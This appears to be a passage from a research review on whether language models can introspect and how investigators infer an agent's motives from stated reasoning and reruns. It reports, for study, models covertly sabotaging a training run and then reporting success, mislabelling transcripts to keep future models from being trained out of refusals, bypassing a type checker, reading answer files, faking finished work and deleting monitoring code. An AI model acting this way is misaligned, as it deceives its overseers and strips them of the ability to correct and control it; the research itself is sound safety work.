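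Between a yes-or-no prediction and an open explanation lies a report of how heavily each factor weighed. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could give one. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose repeatedly between two options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, that differed in five attributes. A character preferred whichever option $o$ had the higher total

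$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $\omega_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.

The models learned to choose accordingly. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the reported weights correlated with those estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and the original models' reports had correlations near zero. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

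Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations for characters left out of that training to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The models may have improved on these new characters partly by getting better at guessing what people usually care about. Researchers could test this by asking another model to guess the same weights.

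Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose as a character does may also teach a model to describe itself as having that character's preferences. In that case, the model's descriptions would be useful but could become wrong if later training changed its choices without changing the descriptions.

### Does a model know more than an outside reader?

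A model could predict its own decisions accurately from information about how similar models tend to behave, without access to its own workings. *Privileged access* means having information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares it to knowing that you are hungry without watching what you do.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. A model wrote a sentence and judged whether its temperature was high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the others. Its answers followed the sentence's style, which any reader could see.

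*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about behaviour more generally. Models' statements about themselves had a correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour, but other models' statements about themselves predicted the same behaviour better, at 0.35. A model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. This suggests that much of what a model says about its own conduct describes AI assistants in general.

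Training could change this, so Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 claims about its own behaviour and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen. They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. The model predicting itself never did better than the other model. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also trained models to predict whether edits would change their answers, and found that the gains did not consistently reflect privileged access.

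*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is the main evidence on the other side. It found that models trained to explain themselves, including how removing part of the input would affect them, did so more accurately than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the study used the same pair of models as they did, but with planted hints. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general habits of the model it is predicting, which takes more data when the behaviours are varied. If the second explanation is right, self-prediction should become more accurate than prediction by other models as the training set grows.

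*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a much larger advantage. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The two roles share a network, so the observer can draw on whatever the assistant computed. The researchers first trained the observer to predict features of the assistant's replies and to describe traits produced by hidden instructions. They later added 4,520 training questions about prompt edits made with CHIVE.

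The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour, including cheating on coding tasks and changing a moral verdict to suit the user. Each score is an average area under the curve, and no method included reasoning before the answer.

| Who answers the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant, after similar training | 0.877 |
| GLM-5.3, an outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
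| Assistant, without the training | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, an outside model trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The paper takes the low scores of the two trained outsiders as evidence of privileged access. However, both did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training on the task. On transcripts in which the assistant might have falsely claimed to be human or to have run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and neither trained outsider scored above 0.63. Such false claims are usually obvious from the text, so lack of access to Qwen's network can't explain the outsiders' low scores on these transcripts. The training was probably a poor fit for these two models. Training GLM-5.3 on the same data would be a fairer comparison.

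It is similarly unclear whether the observer's lead over the untrained GLM-5.3 comes from the training, the shared network or both. The lead disappeared when both models reasoned before giving a probability (0.823 against 0.822). Still, using the observer is a large improvement over simply asking the assistant, and an auditor could benefit from that improvement whatever its source.

### Predictions about whole agent runs

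None of these experiments shows that a model can predict how an edit would change the outcome of a multi-step task. About 9% of CHIVE's main prompts involved tools or standing instructions. A second set of prompts came from longer, simulated conversations, some with tool results, but each test concerned only the model's next reply. The observer study included 40 coding-agent examples, each a single turn with the earlier steps left out. The studies of weights and temperature did not involve agents' work.

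A whole run is harder to predict because an edit can change what the agent looks up next. To predict the effect of removing the fraud flag, a model would have to anticipate the refund agent's new searches and their results, which might include files the agent never opened in the original run.

The funding-email task would make a good first test, because Aditya and Gerson have already measured the answers. After a run in which Kimi K2.5 warned the investors, researchers could ask it how often it would have done so if the system had tracked vehicles instead of people (the measured rate was 35%), or if the email had gone to a reporter (29%). Another model should answer the same questions from the same transcript, and a third should answer them from the task's files alone. If Kimi did no better than the third model, its predictions would add nothing to what a careful reader could guess before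 the run started.

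## Can stated reasons replace ablations when inferring an agent's goal?

If Kimi K2.5 could predict exactly how often it would warn investors after each edit to its files, its predictions would show what affects its warnings. An investigator would still have to work out the agent's goal and whether it would have the same goal in another job.

Getting from an agent's statement to a goal takes three inferences.

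| Inference | In the funding-email task | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From a statement to an influence | The agent cites investors, so concern for investors affected the warning | The agent would have warned them anyway, for another reason |
| From an influence to a motive | Replacing people with vehicles lowers the warning rate, so the agent cares about the people | The edit also reduced the legal risk |
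| From a motive in one scenario to a goal | The agent cared about the people here, so it will protect people elsewhere | It does so only when an email is about to mislead someone |

An ablation directly measures an element's influence but doesn't identify a motive, because an element can influence the agent without being part of its goal. For example, the remark about unchecked logs raised the warning rate, but probably only as an enabling factor.

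A model's motive affects what a developer should do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for user approval should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter. The post defines a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. Both definitions depend on what the model knew, which neither a stated reason nor a measured effect reveals directly.

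### Reading, rerunning or both

Reasoning text takes little effort to collect, is available immediately and is sometimes very specific. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research team that was about to start a training run. Gemini had objected that the run would leave a model unable to withdraw its consent. After a manager said the decision was final, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It planted a file of zeros that made the procedure do nothing, then reported success. It admitted the change only when the manager questioned it directly.

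Gemini's reasoning contains a plan, the log shows Gemini carrying it out, and Gemini's report doesn't mention it. That is enough evidence for an urgent decision to revoke the agent's access without first doing 100 reruns, even if Gemini's deeper motive remains unclear.

Reasoning text can also suggest explanations that an investigator would not have thought of. Claude Opus 4.5 once fabricated web search results when the real ones contained planted, defamatory claims about Anthropic. A closer look suggested that the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), which it had been trained to ignore, although its behaviour had looked like deception. An investigator who could get a correct answer to any yes-or-no question about the model would still have had to think of asking about prompt injection. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*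 argues that readable reasoning is worth preserving for this reason, even if a monitor can predict an agent's behaviour without it.

One argument for relying only on interventions is that the model produces both its reasoning text and its action, so something else may have caused both. *Position* argues that studies of deception, sycophancy and other forms of misalignment often overinterpret what models do, in part because they include too few causal interventions. In the blackmail experiments, for example, sentences about survival looked like the motive but had almost no effect on the outcome.

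An agent's reasoning may also contain no statement of its goal. *Why do models task game*, a study from August 2026, examined agents that make unfinished work look finished. One of its tasks asks for a screenshot of a redesigned web page on a machine where the screenshot tool can't run, and a model fails if it submits a fake without disclosing that it is fake. The study found that when models misreported their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive anyone, with typical lines such as "Let me summarize what I've done."

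However, researchers need a hypothesis before they can test it with an intervention, and the sandbagging dispute showed that the result of even a well-aimed edit can be consistent with two motives. *Model Incrimination*, the paper that the July 2026 post announces, therefore uses reasoning text to form hypotheses and changes to the environment to test them. It applies these two simple methods to six agent tasks and concludes that they are highly effective. For example, it finds that frontier models cheated strategically to score well, while weaker models did not.

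The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour with a more innocent explanation. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make another model better at mathematics, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of copying answers, it stopped. They conclude that it had shown poor judgement. But an agent could infer from having to write the note that someone cares about copying and may check, so even an agent that knew it was cheating might stop. A note that nobody else could read would be a better test.

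The post advises researchers to treat a confirmed prediction as substantial evidence and to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have reason to think the test would have worked. Many failed predictions come from badly built tests, but researchers who applied this rule freely could keep a favoured explanation despite almost any result. The rule needs positive controls, which are cases where researchers know the motive and can check that their test detects it.

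The researchers tried a rough version of such a control with an agent that had to pay back a friend. One copy had secret orders to send the money to an address that differed from the friend's by a single letter. The other had only the honest task, but the researchers replaced the friend's address with the false one everywhere in its context. Both copies sent the money to the wrong address, and a good investigation should incriminate only the one with secret orders. This test is easier than a real incident, because the two copies have different instructions. In a real incident, investigators have to compare rival motives for the same agent's response to the same instructions.

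### How Anthropic's case studies weigh the evidence

In work published on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch and colleagues judge why a model acted by looking at what it seemed to believe, what alternatives it had and what it wrote in its reasoning. They also check how its behaviour changed in ablations and in nearby runs, which repeat the scenario or vary it slightly. They treat the reasoning cautiously because it may be unfaithful.

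In one scenario, a founder was closing his company, and GPT-5.5 helped him hide a $35,000 payment to himself. It never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a similar run, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors the misleading figures. In another, it warned the investors without permission.

These runs show that GPT-5.5 could recognise the fraud, but not whether it did so in the run where it helped. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models in such cases generally failed to detect the harm. That is plausible, but it relies on the models not mentioning the harm, and the hint studies show that models often leave out something that influenced them. A more direct test would add a note from the company's lawyer calling the payment fraudulent. A model that had missed the harm should then stop helping, while one that had noticed it and helped anyway should continue.

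Their strongest evidence comes from a simpler task, in which they could change one sentence and keep everything else fixed. Claude models read 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard version, the prompt also included a statement that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse in this way.

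Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Some judges stated a reason for doing this, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote that the correct label would push future models towards "blindly obeying operators". If this reason influenced the labels, reversing the consequence should reduce the errors. When the prompt instead said that developers would train models out of behaviour labelled "compliant", Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The 90 calls reuse 18 transcripts, so they provide less evidence than 90 separate cases would, but drops of about 70 points are far too large to be due to chance.

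Without the sentence about training, Mythos Preview's error rate was 27.8%. In the errors the researchers inspected from this version, the judges usually exploited a loose rule, for example by arguing that refusing complied with the model's deeper instructions. In the standard version, a judge might make the same argument because it reads the rule that way or to avoid the consequence. One transcript isn't enough to tell which, but the reversal shows that the consequence mattered in most of the errors.

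Changing the answer format reveals more about the motive. All three rows below use the standard consequence.

| What Mythos Preview could do | Wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two labels under a loose rule | 85.6% | At most 14.4% |
| Choose between two labels under a strict rule | 6.7% | About 18% |
| Choose a label or decline, under the loose rule | 4.4% | 0% |

Under the strict rule, most of the remaining responses had no valid label, usually because Mythos Preview refused to choose. The model therefore rarely gave the correct label in any version. A wish not to help train away refusals explains all three rows, whereas a general willingness to lie explains only the first. A developer who saw only the fall in wrong labels might think the stricter rule had removed the motive.

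Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls with the strict rule. The loose rule seems to have let the model act on its concern about training, but it led to few errors when the consequence was reversed.

The team also tested whether the behaviour occurred in a longer task, in which an auditing agent questioned another model at length and then labelled it. With the standard consequence, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. With the consequence reversed, none of the 30 runs contained an error. These results give some support for a goal that extends beyond one task, but the refusals in the main experiment all concerned AI welfare or surveillance. Repeating that experiment with refusals Claude would find petty, such as declining to write a dull advertisement, would show whether Claude protects refusals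 in general or only those it agrees with.

The evidence about Gemini's motive for sabotaging the training run is much weaker. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, so the behaviour was not accidental. In 12 runs, it suggested that it might be in a test. Covert sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the others (4 of 8), but the numbers are too small to rule out a difference. Gemini may have cared about the model's consent, or it may have been acting out a story about a rebellious AI. In the scenario, the team had previously used the same method to remove a model's internal representations of violence. If Gemini also sabotaged a run meant to remove those representations, concern about consent would be an unlikely explanation.

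### A model that avoids work

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a fuller attempt to infer a motive from a stated reason. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a small file to a software library and save the change. It also had to install a type checker, a program that finds places where code handles the wrong kind of data, and set it to block any change that failed the check. The library already contained many such errors, so Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions by finding a way to save its change without fixing them. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

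Kimi's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work." If effort was the reason, workarounds should become rarer as the number of errors falls, and they did, smoothly. The researchers also considered whether Kimi had mistakenly thought that it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have advised leaving them when asked about the task in the third person, but it never did. They conclude that Kimi was lazy, which *Model Incrimination* describes as a disposition towards courses of action that take less effort.

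The first result shows that the number of errors influenced the decision. Laziness is a natural explanation, but more errors also create more chances to break working code and make the job look less like the small change the user requested. Researchers could separate effort from these other factors by varying how much work each error takes to fix. A lazy agent should be more willing to fix two hundred errors that all disappear after one correction than ten errors that each need a long repair.

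The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that an agent that expected disapproval would try to hide its workaround, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after workarounds than after honest fixes.

This is weak evidence of innocence, as the researchers acknowledge, because Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to conceal anything. Workarounds are also rare, so a hundred runs would produce only about 13. Even if Kimi never chose the narrow review after any of them, the true rate of concealment could be as high as about 20%.

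Misalignment, as the post defines it, also doesn't require concealment. In the training-run scenario, several models changed or blocked the run without permission and openly told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs. An agent can knowingly override its user without hiding it. One of Kimi's rationalisations was that its own approach was "more proper" than the user's, which suggests that Kimi knew it was departing from the request. Asking Kimi whether the user would accept the workaround, before it had taken one, would test its knowledge more directly than giving it an opportunity to hide.

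### A model that judges its own cheating

In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking usually read the answer from a file instead of searching for it. Aditya and Gerson asked the model whether reading the file was legitimate. It answered yes about 80% of the time when asked at the end of its own run, but never when asked in the third person.

Taken at face value, the first-person answers suggest an honest mistake, but the third-person answers show that the model could classify the same act as cheating. It may have done so during the task and defended the act afterwards, or the task may have led it to treat the file as allowed. A model that answers at the end of its own run also has its earlier justifications in its context and may continue them. A better-controlled comparison would give the model identical transcripts, including the justifications, and change only whether it is told that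 the transcript is its own.

The gap also weakens the third-person test in the type-checking task. That test relies on the assumption that any misunderstanding Kimi had while working would also appear when it was asked about the task in the third person. But the secret-number results show that Kimi can judge an act differently in the third person than at the end of its own run. So Kimi may have thought while working that it should leave the errors alone, even though it never gave that advice in the third person.

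### Do models have motives at all?

All of this assumes that a model has something like a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* presents an objection, credited largely to Jack Lindsey, that this may be the wrong way to describe a language model. A model may hold a belief while it writes one word and lack it at the next. One part of its network may drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. Some influences on the text may come from the underlying model and have nothing to do with the assistant character it is playing. If so, it would be unclear what we could learn about that character from a single case of blackmail.

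To avoid this problem, the post defines a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across contexts. By this definition, laziness is a motive if it predicts when Kimi takes shortcuts, whatever is happening inside the network. This makes motives testable and allows some behaviour to have no motive. DeepSeek V3.2's hard-to-predict reactions to the note about the sabotaged maths test may be an example of such behaviour.

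*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers a quantitative approach to the same question, dividing models' errors into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If variance dominates, the failures look more like incoherence than the pursuit of a wrong goal. But a rare action can still follow a pattern. Kimi took a workaround in only 13% of runs, yet the rate changed predictably with the number of errors.

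*Why do models task game* applies the definition across many tasks. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour depended on whether it thought anyone would check, how capable it thought the grader was and whether partial success earned points. This counts against explaining fake success as a crude habit that ignores circumstances. Some models also continued to improve their code after hearing that the project was closed and needed no further work, which counts against the explanation that models are just following instructions. A drive to appear successful fits the first finding better than the second, since a closed project left no one to impress. The study's broader description, a collection of behaviours aimed at completing tasks, fits both findings but predicts less.

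The study also found that models that cheated more on agent tasks were more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command that doesn't exist. It calls this weak evidence of a general tendency to bluff. The correlation could also arise because some developers put less effort into preventing both problems, in which case it would be little evidence of any one model's goals.

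The definition is good enough for choosing safeguards, because that only requires predicting behaviour. It gives less support to claims about what a model knew, which we need in order to distinguish misalignment from a mistake. Even if a factor can predict every shortcut an agent takes, we may not know whether the agent understood that its user would object.

### When nobody can replay the incident

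Investigators of a real incident may not be able to run ablations. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, they need at least the full message history and a snapshot of the files. Even with these, they may be unable to reproduce responses from live services that have since changed. The post suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses, but a poor simulation could make the agent suspect it is being tested. Investigators should first check that the unedited reconstruction reproduces the original behaviour at a reasonable rate.

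*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) shows how quickly a replay can diverge from the original run. The study examined agents that operate web pages and sometimes try to use a button or link that isn't there. When the researchers removed the valid option an agent had chosen, the agent invented an option in only 38% of cases, and the run diverged within one step. Corrupting the list of options made no difference if the chosen item also appeared in the agent's history, which is another case of one source of information compensating for another.

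If the model is still available, investigators can resample from saved points in the run without access to its reasoning. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* resampled whole actions by OpenAI's o3, which outsiders cannot restart partway through an output. In runs where o3 had looked at its environment's source code early on, it cheated more often when the researchers kept that action and resampled the rest than when they resampled the action too. Looking at the code therefore contributed to the cheating. It may have done so by showing o3 how to cheat, in which case it enabled the cheating but does not reveal the motive. For a long run, investigators can first resample from the middle, then keep halving the stretch in which the outcome seems to have been decided.

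If the model or its files are gone, only the log and the reasoning text are left. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes earlier work on autonomous agents that treats the randomness of their decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. The same work sorts the records worth keeping into the agent's context, configuration, actions, exchanges with the model and schedule. The reasoning text needs particular caution. Lynch and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model can internally represent that it is being tested without this appearing in its text. They reported that suppressing these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Tools that read a model's internals can't yet generally replace reruns either. In the CHIVE experiments, Anthropic found that adding these tools to the transcript did not improve predictions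 of the effects of edits.

In such a case, an investigator can report what the agent did and which motives fit the record, but should not present any one motive as established. The developer can then choose affordable safeguards that would work even under the most dangerous of these motives. If an agent had deleted its monitoring code, for example, the developer could run the monitor on a machine the agent can't reach, which would help whether the agent was confused or trying to escape oversight.
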